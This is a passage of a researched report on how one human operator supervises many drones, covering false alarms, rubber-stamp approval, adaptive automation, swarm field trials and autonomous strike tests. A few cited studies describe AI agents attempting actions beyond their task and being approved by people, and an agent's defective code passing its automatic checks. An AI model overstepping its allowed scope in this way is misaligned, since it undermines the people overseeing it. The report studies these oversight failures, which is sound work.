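p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

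The fleet sends about 209 flags a day, and only 4.5% of them are real. Halving f to 1% would raise this share to just 8.7%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, describes a high proportion of false alerts as a main cause of alert fatigue. In an extreme example from air traffic control, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months were false.

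A referral, unlike an alarm, means only that the software is unsure. A false referral is one that needed no human decision. A harmless object may still have deserved a look, so not every referral of a harmless object is false. But an operator who sees 20 harmless images for every real one may well come to treat referrals like false alarms.

### Slower responses

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. The other two groups had alerts that were 60% reliable, one with three false alarms and one miss, the other with three misses and one false alarm. The table shows the results for failures during target inspection.

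| Alerts | Failures detected | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

Busy pilots who got frequent false alarms did much worse than those who got no alerts. When pilots were less busy, every group detected every failure, and even unreliable alerts cut the response time from about seven seconds to about three.

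Eye tracking showed that busy pilots with perfect or miss-prone alerts looked at the gauges within about four seconds of an alert, while those with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds. The pilots with frequent false alarms then spent about seven seconds longer than those with perfect alerts checking that the failure was real. With 30 platforms and 30-second reviews, seven extra seconds per review would more than quadruple the mean time to an answer.

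Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot heard at most three false alarms. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used many more alert errors. In that study, 32 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick and watched a hard-to-read gauge. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a fault. One version of the alert sounded for all 40 faults and gave 32 false alarms. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

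When an alert was correct, students used to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect system. Students used to misses took 0.37 seconds, so misses had not damaged compliance. False alarms also damaged reliance. Students used to false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect system even while the alert was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could undermine trust in the whole system.

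### Ignored alerts

People may also stop answering some alerts. Researchers call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is a broader term, which the survey of computer security measures by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the rate of false positives and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

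Probability matching makes people miss real problems if they can't tell which alarms are true. A person who answers a random quarter of the alarms when a quarter are true misses three-quarters of the real problems. In the fleet, where 4.5% of alarms are true, a matching operator would miss more than 95% of the people in danger. To minimize harm, an operator should answer every alarm if the burden of a check is small compared with the harm of a missed case, and none if the burden is too large.

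Low response rates in actual use are harder to interpret. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. If most of these alerts were false, clinicians could have examined them and correctly overridden them.

### When people keep answering

Radar records of 497 air traffic conflict alerts at five facilities, published in 2009, showed that 47% were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered or delayed responses, contrary to a simple cry-wolf effect. Controllers already watch the traffic on radar, so they may have judged many conflicts before the alert sounded. Laboratory experiments suggest that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check whether each one is true, although a heavy load from other tasks weakens this benefit. An operator who gets a clear image with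 each referral is therefore probably better able to check alarms than Bliss and colleagues' students were.

Misses can also be more harmful than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested cockpit traffic alerts that produced four false alarms for every miss. The alerts improved both accuracy and performance on the pilots' other task, and the researchers concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most of the studies that found false alarms to be worse used difficult detection tasks. An earlier study found that false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust when the errors were easy to see.

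### The 70% estimate

Designers often cite 70% as the reliability below which an alert system is worse than none. This figure, which is unrelated to the 70% limit on utilisation, comes from a review by Wickens and Dixon. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues re-examined the review for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012). Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each as positive if people did significantly better with imperfect automation than without it, negative if they did significantly worse, and zero otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

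Rein and colleagues analysed 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of a score. They estimated a break-even reliability of 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any negative effect, and both came from the same research group. One was Dixon and Wickens's 2006 experiment on drone control. People in it did worse on all four measures with 64% reliable alerts than with no alerts, though only two of the differences were significant. With 80% reliable alerts, there was no significant difference. Without these two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point.

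The estimate is even harder to apply to rare events, because reliability also includes every harmless object the software correctly ignores. The classifier in the fleet example is 98% reliable, yet more than 95% of its flags are false. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above their whole interval when they counted a wide range of aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none. The share of alerts that were true did not reliably predict whether automation helped. In one of the studies, people did better with an aid whose alerts were true only 40% of the time.

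### Alerts that show how likely they are

A graded alert shows the operator how likely or how serious a problem is. Grading alerts could reduce the harm from probability matching, because people would answer more of the alerts that are likely to be real. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, the share of true alerts rose from 25% for the weaker alerts to 66% for the stronger ones.

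If an operator receives 50 strong and 50 weak flags, about 45 of them might be real. An operator who can't tell the two kinds apart and answers 45% of the flags will answer about 21 real cases. An operator who can see the strength, and answers each kind at the rate at which it is real, will answer about 25 real cases with the same number of answers. Answering all the strong flags and none of the weak ones would cover 33, with only a few more answers. Grading the flags therefore helps somewhat even if people keep matching their response rate to the flags' reliability, and helps more if they also change their strategy. A theoretical model of blood pressure alarms similarly predicts that tiered alarms would let clinicians rescue more patients.

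The grades have to be accurate, and the misleading confidence scores in Saketos and colleagues' experiments showed that this can't be assumed. Wickens and Colcombe also thought that alerts showing likelihood needed more research.

Reliability grades help only if people use them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds to 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point and 702 civilians of similar age. Participants judged whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still in progress. Civilians changed between 11% and 12% in both cases.

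In the easier trials, civilians switched to wrong AI advice 9% of the time. Kahn and colleagues attribute the cadets' better judgement partly to their education, but cadets had also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for civilians. The civilians had good reason to take advice, since they did little better than chance on their own.

### Approval without examination

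An operator can answer every flag quickly without examining any of them properly, and a manager who measured only delay would see this as an improvement. For example, one operator who spent five seconds on each case instead of 30 could clear all the flags from the swarm of 200 platforms, with a mean time to an answer of 30 seconds.

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment confirmed 35% of the false alarms, although they could read the gauge themselves. More recent experiments with AI systems have found similar behaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people saw prompts asking them to permit actions by an AI agent, including some that went beyond its task. They approved between 40% and 67% of these excessive actions, depending on how the system chose which actions to ask about. The rate was highest among people who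 had written rules in advance and saw prompts only for actions that the rules sent to them. This group saw a different selection of actions from the others, so the result doesn't show that filtering made people less careful.

Agreement with a machine can also be justified. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements using an AI system that flagged possible faults. They accepted 75% of its findings about products, but only 46% were correct according to labels from people who had not seen the findings. Those people may have overlooked many faults, since one reviewer who worked without the findings marked only 38% of the scenes that a majority of reviewers with the findings considered wrong. Uncritical acceptance may also explain some of the difference.

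In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that these checks were incomplete. Participants still missed the defect in 43 of these 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent 5.8 minutes on average when they missed the defect and 10.8 when they found and fixed it. Time was therefore a better sign of careful review than confidence, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

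A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed its checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional obvious error won't keep a reviewer alert through a long series of routine cases.

None of these experiments varied the number of cases per person, so they can't show how quickly review gets worse as a backlog grows. Evidence on the time available per case is more relevant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often,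 but it increased the resulting loss of accuracy.

Some people stop reviewing prompts altogether when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with AI agents. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. These are reports of failures, so we can't tell from them how often prompts prevented harm.

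Software that makes evidence easier to check can speed up review without making it less accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases worked 24% to 34% faster with an assistant that cited the relevant documents. They also became more accurate, both at rejecting invalid cases and at accepting valid ones, so they were not simply approving everything. However, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display of an AI agent's work that made people faster and more confident at finding errors, but not more accurate.

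## Experiments on automation that takes over when the operator is overloaded

In most of the simulator experiments, the level of automation stayed the same for the whole session, whether the operator was rushed or idle. Adaptive automation takes over a task when the operator seems overloaded and returns it once the load has fallen. With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand over a task and when to take it back. This removes the risk of the system misjudging the operator's state, but choosing the settings adds work when the operator has the least time for it.

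### How a system takes over a task and returns it

Suppose an operator reviews flagged images from 30 drones and also approves changes to their routes. When the number of images waiting for review reaches a threshold, say six, the software starts approving route changes itself and notifies the operator. When the number falls to two, the operator resumes approving route changes.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list other signs of overload that the system could use: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models that predict the load, and combinations of these. An event such as an incoming attack is easy to detect, but designers have to foresee it, and the automation would take over even if the operator was coping well.

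The gap between six and two is meant to prevent oscillation. If the software took over and handed back at the same count, the task would move back and forth whenever the queue hovered around that number. Taking over also reduces the operator's load, which can cause the software to hand the task back and raise the load again. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, call this "adaptation thrashing" and warn that it can happen when a system reacts to past workload and communication is slow.

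### Adaptive aid, fixed aid and no aid

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had 16 young adults supervise a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. Participants identified the drone's targets, helped the ground vehicle when it stopped, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever an icon moved on the map. They had no aid in some missions, software took over target identification halfway through in others, and in the adaptive missions it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements. The table shows results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

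| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. People also noticed about a third more changes with the adaptive version than with the fixed one, but adaptation can hardly explain the difference because the two treatments were almost identical. The adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 missions, including all those with a high load, and at the same moment as the fixed aid. It then stayed on until the end of the mission, so the experiment did not test handing work back to the operator.

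Four icon changes are a very small sample for judging an operator. One who notices 60% of changes in the long run would have an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two of the four and receiving help by mistake.

In an earlier trial with 16 other people, participants noticed 13% of the icon changes when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed for help, compared with 35% while they were working on the drone's targets. A referral like this request for help can therefore make an operator miss events elsewhere.

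### Switching by performance or by the clock

The US Air Force tested systems that could raise or lower the level of automation. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several experiments by Calhoun and colleagues in which one person supervised several simulated drones. The software adjusted how much it helped with analysing images according to the person's performance on five kinds of task. People did better with this system than with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred it.

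However, the level of automation rose more often than it fell. Performance improved with more automation because the software did more of the work, and the system had trouble telling whether the operator could manage with less. Calhoun and colleagues then made the criteria for reducing automation easier to meet than those for increasing it. This kept the level lower, and people were still faster and more accurate than with fixed automation. But designers usually prevent oscillation between levels by making it harder to return work to the operator, so reducing oscillation may keep automation too high, and lowering automation may increase oscillation.

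The benefit may also have come from the changes themselves, which could have kept people alert. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared changing the automation level according to the operator's performance with changing it according to elapsed time. The two groups, totalling 24 people, did not differ significantly in performance. A study of this size could have missed a modest advantage, and the level changed more often in the performance-based group. Nobody has yet shown in this simulator that the system helped because it detected overload.

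When Calhoun and colleagues let operators choose the level of automation, the operators detected slightly more changes on the display but took slightly longer over the images. Highly extraverted operators tended to choose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted operators tended to choose a level that required their consent. An organisation that requires consent for certain decisions therefore can't leave this setting to the operator.

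### Brain signals, heart rate and eye movements

Physiological sensors can measure an operator continuously, even when the operator is not touching the controls. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, recorded brain activity from the scalps of 12 trainee air traffic controllers. They first calibrated the system for each person with three minutes of easy traffic and three of heavy traffic. When the workload index rose above the person's threshold, the software simplified the radar display, for example by hiding non-critical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector.

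The aids came on more often in heavy traffic. Controllers responded faster with them than without them, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment compared the aids only with having no aids, so it can't show whether the brain signals were a better trigger than a simple count of aircraft.

In the calibration data, the classifier distinguished easy from heavy traffic with 75% accuracy. If an operator is overloaded for 10% of a shift, and the system is right 75% of the time both during overload and outside it, only a quarter of its interventions will come during overload. Aricò and colleagues averaged the signal over 30 seconds, which should reduce errors but adds a delay. If workload jumps suddenly and the threshold is halfway between the low and high values, the average takes about 15 seconds to reach it.

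Calibrating the system for each operator seems worthwhile. Porat and colleagues cite work by Wilson and Russell in which individually tailored settings had more potential benefit than settings based on group averages. But a raised heart rate, for example, may come from walking as well as from mental effort, so Giolando and Adams combined heart and eye measurements with sensors for voice, movement and background noise. By 2023, Adams's laboratory had applied similar estimates to a person deploying more than 100 robots, according to Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics*.

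Adaptive automation is still mostly experimental. In *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024) studied eight US Army aviators and suggested that such measurements could eventually make adaptive automation possible. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review published in 2026, gives a hypothetical example of a drone surveillance system that could highlight targets when an operator looks at them too little and filter information when mental load stays high.

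Automation triggered by overload also can't help idle operators who fail to notice problems, as in the four-drone experiment. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system for this problem that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain signals and eye tracking and adjusts the automation to match.

### Help that comes after the queue has formed

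Suppose cases arrive at four per minute during a surge and the operator can review two per minute. If the system monitors the operator for two and a half minutes before it acts, as in the experiment with the ground vehicle, about five cases are waiting by then. Even if the software then reduces arrivals to 1.5 per minute, the backlog takes ten minutes to clear. If the system instead acts after 30 seconds, one case is waiting and the backlog clears in two minutes.

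Giolando and Adams tried to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead, using data from 64 people who each supervised a simulated aircraft for 52.5 minutes. Predictions of overall workload four minutes ahead, based on the previous four minutes, had a correlation of 0.57 with the workload calculated from the tasks. Assuming that workload would stay the same gave a correlation of 0.14. A sudden surge of referrals would probably be harder to predict than the load in this test, which changed in regular blocks of seven and a half minutes.

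Warning operators about busy periods does not help if they have to act on the warning themselves. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan found in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005) that the version that forecast busy periods produced the worst performance of the four in the four-drone experiment.

### Handing a task back

In *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018), 31 people steered a simulated car and changed a CD at certain moments. In one version, the software took over the steering when the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and returned it after the driver had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. Drivers stayed closer to the middle of the lane than they did without help. In another version, the software normally steered but gave control to drivers who looked away, and the largest steering errors were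 greater than in the first version.

The eye tracker sometimes lost sight of people's eyes when they turned their heads, and the software counted this as looking away. In a control room, a similar system could wrongly classify an operator studying a second screen as distracted.

Drivers saw a yellow warning for 1.4 seconds before they regained control. The car's steering then jumped to match the angle of the steering wheel. A drone operator faces a similar sudden change when taking back control, because the drones have moved and the software has made decisions in the meantime. If the software returns ten drones at once and the operator needs 20 seconds to catch up on each, just catching up takes more than three minutes. Returning them a few at a time would spread this work out.

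Operators may also lose track of which tasks are theirs and which the system is handling. In the Air Force simulator, people first assigned tasks to drones and then planned the routes, and they did both faster when the two tasks had similar levels of automation. A system that takes over one task and leaves the next to the operator creates the mismatch in automation that slowed them down. With more automation, people also missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes.

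*Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013) compared a trigger that gave more weight to important tasks with one that treated all tasks equally. Performance did not differ significantly, but the changes in automation surprised people less when the trigger reflected the tasks' importance.

### Language-model assistants

Language models can now turn a spoken or written order into a plan for several drones and describe the drones' camera images. This could relieve an operator of planning and some image review, but recent studies give little direct evidence on overload. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) tested such a system without human operators in 255 simulated missions with up to five drones. It counted false alarms separately from mission success.

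In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people reported less workload on all three scales when an assistant helped them with a simulated triage task, and they rated the assistant as reliable and predictable. These ratings don't show whether people would have noticed a wrong summary, since an operator who trusts the summary may stop looking at the image.

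Operators may also overestimate what an assistant allows them to do. After searching with several drones, participants in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) thought they could manage 7.5 drones with a program that advised them what to do next, and 6.8 without it. These figures are the participants' own estimates, and people in the maze experiments overestimated their capacity. The assistant's speed also matters. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robotics experience watched clips of drones carrying out tasks. They generally preferred a system based on language models, but less so for complex tasks, where it took longer to respond.

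### Returning doubtful cases to the machine

The aids in most of these experiments took over tasks that software could do. Referrals are different, because a drone refers a truck to the operator when its classifier can't determine whether the truck is a decoy. If an overload trigger returns the case to the same classifier with the same image, the result will be as uncertain as before.

Returning cases amounts to temporarily raising the referral threshold, which can be reasonable. In the earlier truck example, a long queue raised the threshold from a 15% to a 30% chance of error. During a surge, the system could therefore return cases between those two values, but the operator should keep a case with a 50% chance of error.

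This works only if the percentages are accurate, and a classifier's estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar images. Whatever caused the surge may also make the classifier less accurate. Fog, for example, produces more flags and makes the remaining decisions less reliable, so the system would let the classifier decide more cases when it is performing worst.

Better average results can hide this danger. In the four-drone experiment, the version that fired unless the operator vetoed it did best on several measures, but Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan report that it also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, argue that decision automation should stay at a moderate level unless it is fully reliable.

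### Routine tasks, a second model or fewer platforms

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give the machine routine tasks and leave the doubtful cases to the operator. In the ground vehicle experiment, the software took over identifying targets, which had taken people in the earlier trial about 1.5 seconds each. How much this helps depends on how much of the work is routine. If an operator spends 60% of their time on referrals and 30% on routes, handing over the routes reduces utilisation from 90% to 60%, but if referrals alone take up 90%, there is no suitable work to hand over.

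A second model could review the doubtful cases instead. Suppose the drone refers yes-or-no questions on which its own classifier is right 60% of the time and the second model is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two models agree on 56% of the cases and are right in 86% of those, so the operator reviews only the other 44%. But if the second model makes mistakes only where the first one does, they agree on 80% of the cases and are right in 75% of those. The operator then reviews only 20% of the cases, but the answers the models agree on are less reliable than the second model's answers overall.

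Two models that examine the same foggy image are likely to make the same errors. A second drone with a different view, or a different kind of sensor, would be a better check. If the second model is good enough to settle cases during a surge, it could usually settle them at other times too. The operator would then receive only the cases that neither model could settle, and the next surge would overload the operator again.

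Withdrawing some drones reduces the operator's load without automating any more decisions. Going from 36 drones to 24 would eventually shorten the mean time to an answer from five minutes to 75 seconds, as would raising the threshold enough to remove a third of the flags. But withdrawing the drones would leave a third of the area unwatched. In the building inspections by Xu and colleagues, going from 15 drones to ten would reduce output by about a fifth.

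Removing drones one or two at a time may bring little relief. In experiments by Hunt and colleagues, workload ratings tended to stay raised after small reductions, although some participants described feeling relieved. The researchers suggest a large reduction to reset the operator's workload. For a search with no immediate deadline, sending a third of the drones home is probably safer than having all of them act on guesses, but it is a poor choice when people may be in danger in the area the drones would leave.

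## Field exercises and frontline use of one-to-many drone control

Most of the experiments so far used simulated vehicles. Real ones run out of battery, lose contact and get in each other's way, and the operator has to handle these problems as well as the mission. The most detailed measurements of an operator doing this come from OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) analysed the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at the US Army base Fort Campbell.

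### How one person commanded the swarm

The swarm consisted of small commercial drones and ground robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The swarm commander worked in a closed room and could not see the vehicles. A virtual-reality headset showed the commander a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols for the vehicles and everything they had found.

The team wrote a plan before each mission. In a typical plan, groups of vehicles looked at the outsides of buildings in the first phase, searched for an important target in the second and secured it in the third. The commander started each part of the plan with a signal and gave further orders, called tactics, during the mission. When ordering a survey of a building, the commander could name particular vehicles or let the software pick nearby ones with the right cameras. The vehicles then planned their own routes. In Oregon State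 University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

On 16 November, the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and 74 of them set out in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Fewer were active at any one time because many soon dropped out when they met simulated enemies. Whenever a single commander had more than 100 vehicles in a measured shift, some were simulated. Two commanders shared the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles.

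The commander also had help from people whom the 100-to-one ratio does not count. Other team members watched for danger in the field, ran the software that passed on the orders and replaced drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A team leader often told the commander which tasks to assign next.

### Overload for a few minutes at a time

Adams and colleagues measured workload in 12 shifts, each with one of two commanders. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these data to estimate how much mental effort, listening, speaking and physical effort the work required. Measuring visual effort would have required an eye tracker, which the commander could not wear with the headset, so the researchers used an average value from a model of a different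 task, supervising a single large drone. They weighted all five components equally and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload and 25 or less meant underload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates of the commanders' workload, 377 were in overload and none in underload. Adams and colleagues report the overload share as 3.2%, but these counts give 3.1%, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues also write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently. This is consistent with the small share because workload reached the threshold in eight of the 12 shifts but never stayed above it for longer than four minutes and 15 seconds.

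Overload was also concentrated in certain periods. On 16 November, official visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During that time, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards.

A few minutes of overload would matter if the commander also had to review referrals. Suppose that 30 of the vehicles each flag a case every 20 minutes and that a review takes 30 seconds, as in the earlier examples. If the commander reviews nothing for four minutes and 15 seconds, about six cases pile up. Clearing the backlog then takes about 13 minutes of uninterrupted review, because new cases keep arriving.

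The longest spell occurred on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing as the commander tried to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The number of vehicles was not the main cause. On the day of the visit, much of the load came from freeing vehicles that blocked each other after a mass launch and finding out which ones were still working.

Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when this went on for long. At one point, that commander had to pick out the simulated drones one by one, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. Starting a prepared plan took little effort, as expected from the calculations for group commands. But the commanders had no real way to change a plan once it was running, so they had to respond to new discoveries with separate orders.

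For the final shift, the two commanders divided the town into a western and an eastern half. The researchers measured the workload of only one commander, who stayed below the overload threshold throughout and found the work easier than commanding alone. The other found it harder, partly because the two still had to talk to coordinate and partly because it was sometimes unclear whose orders had caused an event near the boundary.

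The commanders' ratings of their own workload averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47. One commander reported a workload of only 39 during a period of overload that lasted more than three and a half minutes. The commander may have underestimated the load, or the software may have overestimated it, or both. Stress raises the heart rate, and Adams and colleagues think the software wrongly counted part of this increase as physical effort.

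Other problems could have made the estimates too low. The value for visual effort stayed the same even when the commander had the most to look at. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average. The changes in workload during a shift are therefore more informative than the exact share of time spent in overload.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for several hours a week. A soldier with only a short training course would probably find the same swarm harder to command.

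### Printed tags instead of doubtful images

At Fort Campbell, DARPA put up printed tags, square patterns similar to QR codes, to represent enemies, non-combatants, explosive devices and clues, so the vehicles did not have to recognise real people or weapons. When a camera read a tag, the software looked up the tag's number in a table and showed the commander the matching symbol. DARPA chose this method so that the teams could concentrate on building larger swarms.

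A drone could miss a tag, but once it had read one, there was little doubt about the meaning. A tag on the truck in the earlier example would have shown whether the truck was a decoy, so the drone would not have needed to refer it to the operator. The exercise is therefore good evidence that a trained person can command a large swarm, but weak evidence that the same person could also judge its doubtful cases.

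Adams and colleagues expect that a system with real image recognition could increase the commander's workload, because it would make more errors or have to display how confident it was. The increase could be large, since at the rates in the earlier examples, referrals from just 40 vehicles would take up all of one person's time.

Sending the images would also have been difficult. The team had tried live video in earlier OFFSET exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, network capacity was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no contact. A commander would have received many referrals late or without a usable picture.

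### Manual control for the final minutes

Ukrainian forces use one-to-many control to deliver cargo at the front. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that keep a group of drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, which makes them less vulnerable to jamming. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only for the last few minutes.

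This saves the operator from flying the long, routine part of the journey and leaves a person in charge of the part where conditions are hardest to predict, such as whether the drop point is clear. The operator also knows roughly when help will be needed, unlike with a referral, and can prepare for it.

Staggering take-offs should help prevent queues. Suppose each drone flies autonomously for 20 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual control. Ignoring the return flight, one operator could handle seven drones if they arrived one after another, or five while staying busy less than 70% of the time. If seven drones arrived together, the last would have to circle for 18 minutes, which might use up its battery.

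The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the technology systematically, doubled its number of deliveries within a month. This evidence comes from real operations, but the ministry wants to expand the programme. More drones, better weather or greater demand could explain part of the increase. The ministry does not say how many drones each operator controlled.

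*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a ratio of one operator to five bombers. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put a whole raid under a single operator to save manpower. Ukraine has too few soldiers, so a pilot who can run five bombers is valuable even if each bomber performs somewhat worse than it would with its own pilot.

If all five bombers reached their targets together and the pilot took 30 seconds to judge each target, the fifth bomber would wait two minutes before the pilot looked at its target. Staggering the attacks would avoid the queue but give the defenders more warning.

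### Approving an area instead of each target

In a drone test in Sweden in January 2026, people exercised their judgement before the flight. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a BAE Systems drone running software from the Swedish firm Scaleout flew over a test range, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive without anyone approving that particular target.

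People defined the mission beforehand, set the limits within which the drone could act and pressed the start button, although Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes such drones as needing no human input. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone also relied on a map drawn by people. A pilot with a continuous link was on standby but did not have to intervene. This resembled management by exception as long as the link worked, but without it nobody could have vetoed the attack.

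In its own account of tests at the Karlskoga range in Sweden, Scaleout reports that all the recognition and targeting software ran on board. Scaleout names a different drone, so this may have been another flight. The listed target types include missile launchers and command vehicles, which are large and distinctive. Telling an army pickup from a farmer's could be much harder for a classifier.

Approving an area removes the queue for target decisions, because the drone then refers no targets to the operator. One person could approve areas for many drones, and the main limit would be the time needed to check each area. But that person approves all the targets before anyone knows what they will be, and so also accepts the classifier's mistakes.

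The risk depends on how many harmless objects the drone meets. Suppose that 20 civilian vehicles pass through the area during the search, and that the classifier mistakes 2% of such vehicles for military ones. The chance of at least one mistake is then

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

If a smaller area or a shorter search reduced the traffic to ten vehicles, the chance would fall to 18%. An area that was empty when the operator drew it could be full of traffic an hour later, so an approval should expire after a set time. The Swedish test can't show how large this risk would be elsewhere, because a military range in winter probably has no civilian traffic.

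Weapons that choose targets within an approved area have existed for decades. InternetUA mentions the Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s that can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. A radar signal is probably easier to identify than a vehicle in a camera image, so the Harpy's long service doesn't show that camera-guided drones can be trusted in the same way.

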